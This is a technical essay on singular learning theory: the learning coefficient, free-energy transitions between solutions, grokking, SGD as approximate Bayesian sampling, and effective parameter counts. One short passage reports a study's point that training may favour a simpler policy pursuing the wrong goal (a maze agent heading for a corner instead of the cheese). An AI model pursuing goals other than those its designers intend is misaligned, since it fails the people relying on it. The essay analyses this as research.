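The usual sampling estimator of λ, that of Lau and colleagues, also measures at a particular scale. It samples at temperature log n, so its samples have an average excess loss of λ̂ log n/n, where λ̂ is the estimate. For λ̂ = 1,000 and n = 50,000, this is 0.22. At finite n, λ̂ is roughly the slope of log V around that tolerance, which measures how quickly the low-loss region around the network shrinks there. A quadratic penalty of strength γ keeps the samples near the trained network and reduces the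 contribution of a direction with curvature h from ½ to ½ · nh/(nh + γ log n). With n = 50,000 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature 0.02 contributes 0.24. The estimate also depends on how well the sampler explores. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the known convergence guarantees assume a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss can grow, which even linear networks with two or more layers violate, and that the estimator is unbiased only as n goes to infinity. Comparing two networks therefore requires the same n, γ and sampler settings for both.

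## Free energy as a trade-off between fit and complexity

To find which solution the posterior concentrates on, one computes the free energy of each region of parameter space and compares them. The most popular story about singular learning theory comes from this comparison. With little data, the posterior concentrates on simple solutions that fit imperfectly, and as data accumulate it jumps to complex solutions that fit better. In the interview with Murfet, Filan describes the drawings that often illustrate this story, in which the posterior stays around a trefoil for a while, then moves to a figure eight, and finally to a circle. Each successive shape stands for a set of parameters with a lower loss and a larger λ than the one before.

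### Local free energies

The evidence Z_n is an integral over parameter space, so it is the sum of the integrals over separate regions. Let Z_n(U) be the integral over region U and F_n(U) = −log Z_n(U) its local free energy. The posterior probability of U is Z_n(U)/Z_n, so the odds of region A against region B are

exp(F_n(B) − F_n(A)).

A difference of 10 in free energy gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. If the best parameter in U is a local minimum w* of the expected loss, the local free-energy formula gives

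F_n(U) ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n.

When two regions fit the data equally well, the first terms cancel and the odds of A over B become n^(λ_B − λ_A). With coefficients of 10 and 50 and 10,000 observations, the odds are 10^160 to 1 for the region with the lower coefficient. *Patterning* therefore describes λ as determining which algorithm the posterior favours among those with equal loss.

When the losses differ, the first term eventually decides, because n grows faster than log n. Write δL for the extra loss of the simpler region and δλ for the extra coefficient of the more complex one. Elliott and colleagues equate the two free energies and obtain a critical data set size n*, which satisfies

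n*/log n* = δλ/δL.

Below n* the posterior prefers the simpler region, and above it the region that fits better.

### Two regions

Suppose region A has λ = 10 and region B has λ = 50, and A's loss is 0.001 higher. Then δλ/δL = 40,000, and the two regions have equal free energy near n = 527,000. The last column of the table adds a constant of 300 to the free energy of A.

| n | Extra loss in A, 0.001n | Extra complexity of B, 40 log n | F(A) − F(B) | With the constant |
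|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 276 | −275 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 368 | −358 | −58 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 461 | −361 | −61 |
| 300,000 | 300 | 504 | −204 | 96 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 553 | 447 | 747 |

A negative difference means that A has the higher posterior probability. Without the constant, the switch to B is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the free energies. They go from 99:1 in favor of A to 99:1 in favor of B within about 10,000 observations, or 2% of n*.

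The constant moves the balance point from 527,000 observations to about 185,000 and creates a second one near 1,900, below which B has more posterior mass. As n grows, the posterior therefore moves from the complex region to the simple one and later back again. The first move is the opposite of the simple-to-complex order in the popular story. Without a constant, A's advantage peaks at 384, at n = 40,000, so with a constant above 384 in B's favour, A never has more posterior mass than B. A constant of 300 in A's favour delays the switch to B until about 846,000 observations.

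An ordinary model can have a constant of 300, since small differences in curvature add up over many parameters. The prior can also produce a constant that large. With a standard normal prior on each weight, it does so if the squared length of the parameter vector is 600 greater in A than in B. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prior can delay or eliminate a transition, and they treat whether the lower-order terms can be ignored as an empirical question. Murfet tells Filan that unknown lower-order terms could prevent the predicted transitions even in toy systems.

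The formula for n* also leaves out the randomness in the sample loss L_n, which is part of the local free energy. If B matches the true distribution exactly, the difference in loss on a single observation has a variance of about 0.002. At the balance point, the total difference of 527 then varies between data sets with a standard deviation of about 32, which moves the switch by about 35,000 observations in either direction. If neither region contains the true distribution, the variance could be as large as 1. The regions would then be nearly tied in the earlier sense, and many data sets would favour the wrong one at 527,000 observations.

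The posterior can switch abruptly between two regions with the same learning coefficient, so an abrupt switch is not evidence that the coefficients differ. If regions A and B both have λ = 50 but B's constant term is 300 higher, the posterior prefers A until n reaches 300,000 and then switches to B as suddenly as it would if the coefficients differed. Carroll argues in a comment that transitions are far less natural in regular models, because all their parameters have the same complexity. This is true of the log n term, but the constant terms can still differ.

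### When the local formula holds

The local formula depends on the two conditions of Lau and colleagues mentioned earlier. One is that no equally good parameter in the ball around w* has a smaller coefficient than w*. For K = a⁴b², a ball of radius 0.4 around (½, 0) meets this condition, but a ball of radius 0.6 reaches the axis a = 0, where the coefficient is ¼ instead of ½. The free energy of the larger ball therefore grows like ¼ log n, rather than the ½ log n predicted from the coefficient at its centre.

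Shrinking the ball satisfies the condition but changes what one compares. If A is a valley with 1,000 flat directions and a uniform prior, halving the ball's radius divides its share of the valley by 2^1000 and adds 693 to its free energy. In the two-region example, this would be enough to keep A from having the lower free energy at any n, although the valley has not changed. The size of the ball affects the constant term but not the coefficient λ.

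The other condition, relatively finite variance within the ball, does not automatically hold in every region of the popular story, because one region always has a loss above the global minimum. Elliott and colleagues state that one must verify their version of the condition at degenerate minima that are not global, and that their conclusions about transitions depend on it. They also note that a formula using the expected regret instead of its estimate from data does not need such a condition. That formula describes the geometry of each region correctly but leaves out the effect of sampling.

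### From more data to more training

The formula compares posteriors for different amounts of data, whereas training a neural network produces a path through parameter space. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly moves the weights a small step down the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples. Applying the popular story to training therefore requires replacing the number of observations with the number of steps, and a probability distribution over all parameters with the position of a single network.

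No theorem justifies either replacement. Lau and colleagues say that the role of λ in inductive bias, a model's tendency to prefer some solutions over others, is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that it extends to SGD. Levine makes the same distinction. Murfet tells Filan that going from more samples to more training steps gives predictions to check, but that theory doesn't justify the step. Carroll's opening post, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, describes the core theorems as proven and their implications for modern deep learning as speculative.

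The first replacement is easiest to defend when every batch contains new data. After S steps with B examples each, the network has seen BS examples, and Elliott and colleagues use this number as n. The correspondence fails when training reuses a fixed data set. A hundred passes through 50,000 images take millions of gradient evaluations, but the posterior still has n = 50,000.

The running example shows that training can have plateaus and sudden drops for reasons unrelated to n. Take the true slope c = 2 and let a and b follow the gradient of the expected loss ½(ab − 2)² from a small common starting value s. Near the origin both parameters grow like s·exp(2t), where t is the number of steps times the step size. The loss therefore stays close to 2 at first, then falls quickly to zero. The product ab reaches 1, half its final value, at t = 3.6 when s = 0.001 and at t = 7.1 when s = 0.000001.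 The length of the plateau depends on the starting point, while the amount of data is effectively infinite throughout. A posterior with that much data would already be on the hyperbola ab = 2.

Elliott and colleagues describe a more careful link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023. Under this hypothesis, if training moves abruptly from one plateau to another, the posterior should make a corresponding transition between the same two regions as n grows. The two transitions need not happen at the same time, and not every Bayesian transition has to appear in training. However, the hypothesis associates each plateau with a local minimum, while the plateau in the running example lies near a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions.

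Researchers can also study a network during training without claiming that its training path follows the posterior. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each training checkpoint as a "local Bayesian model", which gives a definite distribution to sample from at every checkpoint. But many checkpoints are not local minima of the expected loss, and when the loss is lower at the edge of the neighbourhood than at the checkpoint, the local free-energy formula does not apply to that checkpoint.

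### Training settings and the estimated coefficient

Lau and colleagues tested whether training favors small λ in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, using the small photographs in the CIFAR10 data set. They varied the learning rate (the step size), the batch size and the momentum (how much of the previous step carries over) one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. Most of the networks reached zero training loss, so they did not differ in training loss. An explicit penalty on large weights had the same effect.

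This is a correlation between the estimate and test accuracy across training settings. The free-energy formula contains no learning rate, batch size or momentum, so it cannot be used to predict their effects, and the experiment did not compare the free energies of competing regions. The result could also be explained by training favoring shallow curvature. Gradient descent with a large step size is unstable in sharply curved directions, which the estimator weights more heavily than shallow ones at finite n. Training could therefore lower the estimate by reducing curvature, without changing the exponent.

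### Memorising and generalising solutions

Grokking seems to be a good case for comparing regions, because a network that has memorised its training examples and one that has learned the rule can both have nearly zero training loss. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn addition modulo a prime p. Each network has one hidden layer of K neurons, which square their inputs. In their main experiment, they used p = 53 and K = 1,024 and averaged over 100 random seeds.

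The estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen examples climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. The estimate used only training data, so it could not simply reflect the test results. The trace of the Hessian, a conventional measure of curvature, behaved much like the estimated λ until the end of the transition. After that, the trace rose while the estimate continued to fall.

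The time course is again a correlation. If the training losses are equal, the log n term favours the simpler solution whatever the value of n, so it doesn't explain why the network memorises first. The delay must come from the optimiser or from terms that the formula omits. Cullen and colleagues likewise use λ to rank the solutions and leave the timing to the dynamics of SGD. In their account, grokking goes from complex to simple, the opposite of the popular story.

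Their theoretical formulas do not yet establish this ranking. For a memorising solution with the first layer frozen at its initial weights, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. For a generalising solution without special structure, λ = K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorising range is 2,783 to 27,136 and the generalising value is 80,896, so the generalising solution is more complex by these formulas.

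Two features of the formulas may account for this. Cullen and colleagues say that a solution that effectively uses fewer distinct neurons has a proportionally smaller λ. Here, λ would fall below the memorising upper limit if the solution used 343 neurons or fewer. The memorising values may also be too low for the whole network, because freezing the first layer excludes two-thirds of the weights. In other experiments, Cullen and colleagues found that the final estimate of λ grew linearly with both p and K, as their formula predicts, but they did not test whether λ log n determines which solution SGD reaches.

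### Stages in reinforcement learning

Elliott and colleagues tested the predicted order of solutions more directly. They trained a convolutional network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The reward for reaching the cheese shrinks by a small percentage with each step. With probability α, the cheese is equally likely to be in any cell, and otherwise it is in the top-left corner. There are only 14,520 possible combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could compute the regret exactly.

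Training often went through three phases. In the first, the mouse moved up or left at random. In the second, it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. In the third, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. For 25 networks with α = 0.6 and a reward that shrank by 2% per step, the average estimates of λ in the three phases were 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. At each transition, regret fell and the estimate of λ rose, as the trade-off predicts. Elliott and colleagues had chosen these settings because they produced two transitions most often. When the reward shrank by only 1% per step and α was 0.6 or 0.7, the networks skipped the second phase.

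These results test a qualitative prediction of the formula, so they go further than a correlation with test accuracy. A rough calculation shows that they do not test the critical data set size. In the second phase, the mouse misses the cheese whenever reaching it requires a move right or down, which happens in about 42% of episodes. With the shrinking reward taken into account, these misses add about 0.37 to the regret. Given a difference of 203 in λ, the posterior would switch to the third phase after about 4,600 episodes. Elliott and colleagues show one run in which the network had still not reached the third phase after 2,000 gradient steps. Even at ten episodes per step, it would have seen 20,000 episodes by then.

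This mismatch is not a clear refutation, because the posterior depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but moves the predicted switch earlier, to about 310 episodes. In ordinary Bayesian learning, log probability fixes the units of loss, so the scale is not arbitrary. A numerical test in reinforcement learning would have to set the reward scale in advance and then check whether the timing of transitions changes with δλ and δL as predicted.

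Elliott and colleagues also draw a conclusion about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. When δλ exceeds (n/log n) times the difference in regret, the posterior can prefer a simpler policy that pursues the wrong goal, such as reaching the corner instead of the cheese. This holds for their idealised posterior if the constants are small. They leave open how closely actual training follows that posterior.

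### Gradient descent as an almost Bayesian sampler

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to derive the missing link by modelling late SGD training as diffusion through a porous material. Low-loss parameters are the open spaces in the material, and λ describes their geometry. If the weights reach a steady state within a region, their density there is proportional to exp(−γL/D), where L is the training loss, D measures how fast the noise spreads the weights and γ is the strength of the pull toward lower loss.

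This has the form of a Bayesian posterior with a different temperature. The factor γ/D replaces n, so reducing the noise corresponds to adding data, but training for more steps at the same noise level does not. The popular story also depends on how probability divides between two regions, which a steady state within one region does not determine. In the conference version, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) limit the claim to plain SGD and to a local steady state "if it exists".

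In one test, Hennick and De Baerdemacker measure how far the weights have moved after time t. The theory predicts a distance proportional to t^(d_s/(2λ)), where d_s, the spectral dimension, describes how fast the diffusion spreads. It also requires d_s ≤ λ. Six language and vision models satisfied this inequality, and a power law closely fitted the movement of their weights. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate d_s by multiplying the fitted exponent by 2λ, so the inequality reduces to the exponent being at most ½, whatever λ is. Any process that spreads no faster than ordinary diffusion would pass.

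Another test compares SGD with a posterior, using many copies of a small network trained on points arranged in two crescents. The solutions were grouped into clusters, and a sampler approximated the posterior probability of each cluster. SGD favoured a different cluster from the posterior, but after a correction based on the paper's theory, the two distributions nearly agreed, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.009. The correction uses D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s), where ξ is a length scale. The value ξ = 0.5 was chosen after checking how well different values fitted the SGD results, so some of the agreement comes from the fit. The paper also describes diffusion as faster where λ is small, but with ξ below 1 its formula makes diffusion slower there.

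The crescent experiment compares SGD with Bayesian learning more directly than the other three studies do. It does not test the λ log n term. Testing that term would require changing n and checking whether the odds between clusters change by the predicted power of n.

A preference for degenerate solutions may be explainable without a posterior. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses gradient descent with added random noise on a fixed data set, where the loss is zero along a whole set of parameters. The noise pulls the parameters towards the more singular parts of this set, and the pull grows without limit as they get closer. This happens during training and does not require n to grow. The analysis covers exact minimisers of the training loss, and it is still unknown whether a similar pull exists among parameters that nearly minimise it.

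## What an effective number of parameters counts

The complexity term λ log n in the free energy equals that of a regular model with 2λ parameters. In this sense 2λ is an effective number of parameters.

If the loss is a sum of squares of d′ parameters and the remaining parameters have no effect, then 2λ = d′, so 2λ counts the parameters that affect the loss. Carroll's post calls such a model minimally singular and points out that one can discard the parameters that have no effect and use classical statistics. In other models 2λ can be a fraction, and with some priors it exceeds the number of parameters.

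### What the Hessian misses

For the loss w⁴, the learning coefficient is ¼, and the effective number of parameters is twice that, so w counts as half a parameter. A more obvious count is the rank of the Hessian at the optimum, which is the number of independent directions in which the loss has nonzero curvature. The second derivative of w⁴ is zero at w = 0, so the rank is 0, even though the data constrain w. Carroll calls a count of zero "ridiculous" for a loss of this kind.

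How far off can the rank be? Let P be an optimal parameter in the interior of the parameter space, where the loss has Hessian rank r. A smooth change of coordinates splits the loss near P into r squares plus a remainder that depends only on the other d − r coordinates. The remainder has no quadratic part, and because the loss cannot fall below its minimum it has no cubic part either. It is therefore at most a multiple of the fourth power of the distance, for which each coordinate counts as half a parameter. So the local coefficient satisfies

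r ≤ 2λ(P) ≤ r + (d − r)/2.

The rank r is at most 2λ, and 2λ exceeds it by at most (d − r)/2, half the number of directions the rank leaves out. Graziani subtracts the rescaling symmetries from d, then uses the upper bound for neural networks. For the running example y = abx + noise with c = 2, this subtraction leaves d = 1 and r = 1, so both bounds give 2λ = 1.

A computed Hessian also rarely has exact zeros. At w = 0.01, for example, the second derivative of w⁴ is 0.0012. Whether w counts as a parameter then depends on the cutoff, and no cutoff can give a count of one half.

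Counting constraints can instead overestimate the effective number of parameters, 2λ. If the optimal parameters form a set of dimension k, it takes d − k independent conditions to pick out that set, and this number is called its codimension. The loss rises at most like the square of the distance from the set, so 2λ ≤ d − k.

| Loss, at the origin | Parameters | Hessian rank | Codimension | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
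| w² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3/2 |
| w₁²w₂² | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (y² − x³)² | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5/6 |

### Sums and products

A count of separate things should be additive. When the loss is a sum of parts that share no parameters, 2λ is additive because the volume exponents add, as shown earlier. For example, the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ has λ = ¾, so its effective number of parameters is one and a half.

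A product of two such parts has the smaller of their learning coefficients, so w₁²w₂⁴ counts as half a parameter. If the coefficients are equal, the product has the same λ and the multiplicities add, because the zeta function of the product is the product of the two zeta functions.

A product is small as soon as one factor is, without every part having to be small as in a sum, so adding a factor can lower the count but never raise it. For a chain of L weights, y = a₁a₂⋯a_L x + noise with a true slope of zero, 2λ is 1 for every L, and the multiplicity is L. If all the layers share a single weight, the model is y = a^L x + noise, the loss is proportional to a^(2L), and 2λ = 1/L. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues report that the exact coefficient can also fall as layers are added in networks with repeated weights and power activations.

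Neither rule applies to parts that share parameters. For example, the loss w₁² + w₁²w₂² equals w₁²(1 + w₂²). The second factor is never zero, so λ = ½, whereas adding the two terms' learning coefficients would give ½ + ½ = 1.

Matrix factorisation has shared parameters throughout, since each entry of the product AB is a sum of products that overlap with those in other entries. The earlier formula for two k × k matrices with a true product of zero gives 2λ = 3k²/4 for even k. With k = 2, that is three effective parameters out of eight weights. A direct count finds the same number, but only at the right optimal parameters:

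- At A = B = 0, the Hessian is zero and the count is 0.
- At A = 0 with B invertible, every change to A changes the product, and the count is 4.
- At a pair of rank-one matrices with AB = 0, small changes to A and B can move the product in only three of its four directions, and the count is 3.

For general k, if A has rank s and B has rank k − s, the count is k² − s(k − s). It is smallest when s is as close as possible to k/2, which gives 3k²/4 for even k and (3k² + 1)/4 for odd k. These match the exact values Aoyagi and Watanabe derived in 2005. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) obtains only 2λ ≤ k² from a calculation at A = B = 0, and presents the case as an example where the paper's upper bound is too high.

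Miki Aoyagi has since found a formula for the learning coefficient of linear networks with any number of layers. Lau and colleagues used it to check their estimator against the true values on networks of up to 100 million parameters. These are the largest networks with known coefficients, but they can compute only linear functions.

### Crossings and cusps

For x²y², λ is ½ everywhere on the two axes, including where they cross, and only the multiplicity is different at the crossing. The crossing is therefore not a specially simple solution in this example, though it can look like one in drawings of singular models, which often show a curve of optimal parameters that crosses itself.

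A cusp lowers the learning coefficient λ. The loss (y² − x³)² is zero along the curve y² = x³, which comes to a sharp point at the origin. Elsewhere on the curve, y² − x³ can serve as a coordinate, so the loss is the square of one coordinate and λ = ½. The Newton polygon of y⁴ − 2x³y² + x⁶ at the origin has an edge from (6, 0) to (0, 4), which crosses the diagonal at (12/5, 12/5). The loss satisfies the conditions of the polygon rule from Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, so λ = 5/12 at the origin.

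Rescaling explains the difference. Measuring x in units of ε^(1/6) and y in units of ε^(1/4) turns the near-optimal region around the cusp into |y² − x³| < 1. The arms of this region narrow like x^(−3/2), fast enough that their total area is finite, so the volume is proportional to ε^(1/6 + 1/4) = ε^(5/12). The corresponding region for the crossing, |xy| < 1, has arms that narrow only like 1/x, which produces the earlier logarithm.

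Graziani also contrasts cusps with crossings, or nodes, but both are singularities of a different set, the functions that a network can compute. Suppose a model has one parameter t, which determines the mean of two-dimensional normal data. If the mean is (t² − 1, t³ − t), the curve of possible means crosses itself at (0, 0), which it reaches at both t = 1 and t = −1. When the true mean is (0, 0), there are two separate optimal parameters with an ordinary quadratic loss around each, so λ = ½ and m = 1, as for any other point on the curve. If the mean is (t², t³) instead, the curve has a cusp at t = 0. When the true mean is (0, 0), the loss is ½(t⁴ + t⁶), and λ drops to ¼.

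Graziani proves a general version for networks whose activation function is a power. The result depends on the rank of the derivative of the network's function with respect to its weights. If this rank is maximal at every parameter that gives the true function, λ and m have the same values as for a typical function, even at a node. If the rank drops at one of these parameters in the interior, and the network has no redundant neurons there, λ is strictly lower. In one of the worked examples, a singular function has λ = 4 and m = 1, the same values as its non-singular neighbours. Parameters near the optimum produce functions on only one branch of the crossing, so the local loss does not depend on the other branch.

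For some of these architectures, the rank drops only when there are redundant neurons. One example is a network with one hidden layer, an activation of third or higher power, at least as many inputs as hidden neurons, and at least as many hidden neurons as outputs. In such networks, λ can be lower than usual only if the true function is one that a network with redundant neurons can produce, or a limit of such functions.

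### The same network with different truths

Spare neurons are the main source of low counts in ordinary networks. Consider a network with one input, one output and H hidden neurons,

y = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + ⋯ + a_H tanh(b_H x) + noise,

and suppose that the true function is zero. Near b = 0, the Taylor series of tanh turns the output into a multiple of x plus a multiple of x³, and so on through the odd powers. Up to constants, the coefficients are

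Σ a_h b_h, Σ a_h b_h³, Σ a_h b_h⁵, …

and all of them have to be small. Reducing every input weight to size ρ costs a factor of ρ^H in volume. In return, the later coefficients become negligible, and the output weights need to satisfy only the first few conditions. The best choice of ρ for a given tolerance determines an upper bound on λ.

Kurumadani restates the result as a shopping problem. The budget is the spare neurons' number of input weights, and the demand is their number of output weights. Each condition is an item whose price is its degree in the input weights, here 1, 3, 5 and so on. Buying the cheapest items first, with fractions allowed, gives an upper bound on the spare neurons' contribution to 2λ. With H = 100, the budget of 100 buys exactly ten items, since 1 + 3 + ⋯ + 19 = 100. The network's 200 weights therefore count as at most ten parameters. The bound is exact for one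 input and one output. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) quotes the known formula, which gives 2λ = √H whenever H is a perfect square.

If the true function needs some of the neurons, the weights of those neurons count in full. The table applies Kurumadani's rule to a network with six hidden neurons and 12 weights, for typical true functions of each kind.

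| Neurons in the true function | Count for those neurons | Count for the spare neurons | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.67 | 5.67 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

In the middle row, the lowest coefficient occurs at optimal parameters where the spare neurons have zero output weights but share the input weight of a neuron that the true function needs. The same rule gives 1.67 there, compared with 2 where all the spare neurons' weights are zero. In the first case, small changes to the needed neuron can absorb the condition with the lowest value, so the values start at 2 instead of 1. For tanh networks with one input, Kurumadani finds that the better of the two bounds agrees with the exact coefficient.

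A network with more trainable weights can have a lower effective parameter count, 2λ. Watanabe compares training all the weights of a tanh network with training only the output weights, with the input weights fixed at random values. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, there are a million output weights. When only these are trained, the model is regular, so 2λ is also a million. Training the input weights as well doubles the number of trainable weights but lowers 2λ, at least when the true function is zero.

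Training the input weights instead of fixing them at random cannot raise λ. Let Z(b) be the evidence with input weights fixed at b. Fixing them at random gives an average free energy of E[−log Z(b)], and training them gives −log E[Z(b)], where both averages are over the prior. By Jensen's inequality, the second is never larger than the first, whatever the data and the true function. If training raised λ, the second would be larger given enough data.

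Watanabe puts λ at no more than about 13,737 in this example, but the formula behind that figure is for very wide networks and does not apply at these sizes. It relies on a simplification that assumes the relevant polynomials have very high degree, which requires far more than 10,000 neurons when there are 100 inputs. Watanabe's bound before the simplification gives 170,000. The shopping rule agrees with this bound. With a budget of a million, 10,000 items at 1 each and about 17 million at 3 each, one can buy 10,000 + 330,000 = 340,000 items, which is twice 170,000. The count therefore falls from 1,000,000 to at most 340,000, which is still a large reduction.

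### A prior can raise the count

If the prior is positive everywhere, λ is at most d/2, where d is the number of parameters. Introductions often state this bound, and Carroll's version is correct because the post assumes such a prior. If the prior density is zero at the optimum, 2λ can exceed d.

Take K = w² on [−1, 1], with prior density (3/2)w². The zeta function is

ζ(z) = (3/2) ∫ |w|^(2z) w² dw = 3/(2z + 3),

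so λ = 3/2 and a single parameter counts as three. In fact the idealised evidence is the same as for a round bowl in three dimensions. The volume at distance r from the centre of such a bowl is proportional to r², which is exactly the weight that this prior gives to parameters at distance r from zero.

This matters because one standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, vanishes at singular points. It is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, and statisticians use it because it does not depend on the choice of parameters. For the model y = w² + noise with true mean zero, K = w⁴/2 and the Fisher information is 4w², so the Jeffreys density is proportional to |w|. With a uniform prior on w, the earlier formula (h + 1)/(2k) gives λ = ¼. With the Jeffreys prior, h = 1 and k = 2, so λ is ½ again. The effective number of parameters, 2λ, rises from ½ to 1, although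 the set of distributions in the model is the same.

The bound can also fail when the best parameter is at the edge of the parameter space. Suppose the data have mean −1 and variance 1, and the model's mean w can only range from 0 to 1. The best parameter is w = 0, where the loss has a positive slope. The excess loss is w + w²/2, so the near-optimal volume is proportional to ε. Therefore λ = 1, and this one parameter counts as two.

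### What the count says about prediction error

The Bayes predictive distribution has an average excess loss of λ/n on new data, compared with d/(2n) for a regular model. The common claim that networks with a small λ generalise well rests on this result, but the result does not give the excess loss of a single set of weights.

Other prediction errors involve the singular fluctuation ν, which appeared earlier in the posterior's average excess loss, (λ + ν)/n. We can define ν by taking the posterior variance of the log-likelihood for each observation and summing over observations. For large n, the average of this sum is 2ν, which equals d in a regular model that contains the truth. Statisticians also use the sum as an effective number of parameters in its own right. The two counts, 2λ and 2ν, therefore agree in the regular case but generally differ otherwise.

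For y = w² + noise with true mean zero and a uniform prior, λ is 0.25, and numerical integration gives ν ≈ 0.17. The predictive distribution has an average excess loss of 0.25/n, compared with 0.42/n for a single parameter drawn from the posterior. The generalisation gap, which is the difference between the predictive distribution's loss on new data and on its training data, averages 2ν/n, or about 0.35/n. So λ alone does not determine this gap, even in Bayesian learning.

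Maximum likelihood, which selects the parameter that fits the data best, can have an average excess loss far above λ/n. Suppose the data are normal in D dimensions with true mean zero, and the model's mean is a length t times a unit vector described by D − 1 angles. Then K = t²/2 whatever the angles are, so with a uniform prior on t and the angles, 2λ is 1 for every D. But the model can produce any mean up to some maximum length, so maximum likelihood selects the sample mean, and its average excess loss is D/(2n). For D = 100 this is 50/n, a hundred times λ/n.

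In that example, maximum likelihood behaves as if every parameter counted, but this isn't a general rule either. If the mean of two-dimensional data has to lie on one of the two coordinate axes, maximum likelihood picks the axis along which the sample mean is farther from zero. The average excess loss is (1 + 2/π)/(2n), or about 0.82/n, which is between the 0.5/n of a model with one axis and the 1/n of a model with a free mean. In general, n times the excess loss converges to a random variable that depends on the maximum of a Gaussian process, as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* notes in one of its proofs. λ does not determine this maximum, which depends on how many different ways the model can fit noise.

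Training a neural network produces a single set of weights, so it is closer to maximum likelihood or a single posterior sample than to a posterior average. Neither λ/n nor d/(2n) is a proven formula for the trained network's test loss.

### Compression as a test of the count

A network with few effective parameters should take few bits to store. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* tests this on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The main experiment clips the largest weights, then rounds every weight to one of n_q evenly spaced values. The critical n_q is the smallest one at which the loss rises by no more than 0.5 nats. For each model size, the paper compares the critical n_q with the estimated local learning coefficient at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps.

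Checkpoints with higher estimates needed finer rounding. The relation was nearly linear over much of training, with R² of at least 0.98, though the fits exclude some checkpoints. Other forms of compression gave weaker results. With weight matrices replaced by low-rank products, compressibility mostly followed the estimate, but for the largest model it levelled off late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave roughly the expected pattern, but adding equal noise to all weights did not. The curves for removing attention heads were too irregular to compare.

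The paper's theoretical argument compares volumes. A grid with spacing h divides a d-dimensional space into cells of volume h^d. Setting this equal to the near-optimal volume ε^λ gives

bits per weight = log₂ n_q ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

This formula makes the logarithm of n_q linear in λ, whereas the plots show n_q itself as linear in λ. The sizes do not match either. The estimates of λ are in the hundreds, and with λ = 500, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 0.00000007 bits per weight, or about 500 bits for the whole model.

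A cell can also have the same volume as the near-optimal region without fitting inside it, and the paper itself calls the comparison a surrogate. Suppose a loss with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, is w₁². The formula allows a spacing of ε^(1/4) for both, but w₁ needs a spacing of about √ε. A code could reach the total of λ log₂(1/ε) bits by using all of them for w₁ and none for w₂, which is impossible when every weight is rounded to the same grid.

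The estimates are probably far from the true coefficients. The paper lists "unrealistic values for large networks" among the open problems. If λ were 500, then with 100 billion training tokens λ log n would be about 12,700 nats, or 2.3 kilobytes, which is implausibly little for a language model. The sampling temperature is part of the reason. The usual inverse temperature of 1/log n made sampling unstable, so the paper fixes nβ, the factor that multiplies the loss, at 30. The estimate is 30 times the average rise in loss among the samples, so an estimate of 100 means an average rise of 3.3 nats per token. That is several times the tolerance in the rounding experiment and far from the limit that defines λ.

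A correlation would be likely even if the estimates had little to do with λ. Both quantities rise during training, and the paper reports that plotting the critical n_q against the training step gives similar curves. The estimator perturbs the weights at random and measures how much the loss rises, and rounding also perturbs the weights. The experiment is good evidence that the estimate tracks how sensitive a network is to such changes. Showing that 2λ counts the parameters one has to store would require a compression method that gives more bits to sensitive directions, applied to networks whose coefficients are known exactly.

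## Whether a low learning coefficient means a simple function

Introductions often take a low λ to mean that a network has found a simple function. They reason that when near-optimal parameters fill a large volume, it takes little information to pick out one of them, so the behaviour they produce must be simple, and simple solutions tend to generalise. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objects that a model can just as well have a low λ at a complicated function.

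The argument that a low learning coefficient λ means a simple function relies partly on a theorem that a large volume implies a short description. But the length of that description is measured with the model already given, and λ measures how fast the volume shrinks, not how large it is.

### Counting parameter settings

Ege Erdil sets out the reasoning without any geometry in *My impression of singular learning theory*. A computer stores the parameters of a network as a string of N bits, so there are 2^N possible settings, and each setting computes some function. Erdil defines the complexity of a function as minus the logarithm of the number of settings that compute it. Measured in bits, and with a constant added so that it starts from zero, this is

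c(f) = −log₂(share of all settings that compute f).

With N = 20 there are about a million settings. A function that 1,024 of them compute has complexity 10, and a function that only one computes has complexity 20.

Erdil then assumes that SGD ends at each setting with a probability proportional to exp(−βL), where L is the loss and β depends on the learning rate. The earlier doubts about treating SGD as a sampler apply here too. All settings that compute f have the same loss, so the probability of f is proportional to 2^(−c(f)) exp(−βL(f)). If two functions fit equally well and one is ten bits less complex, the less complex one is 1,024 times as likely.

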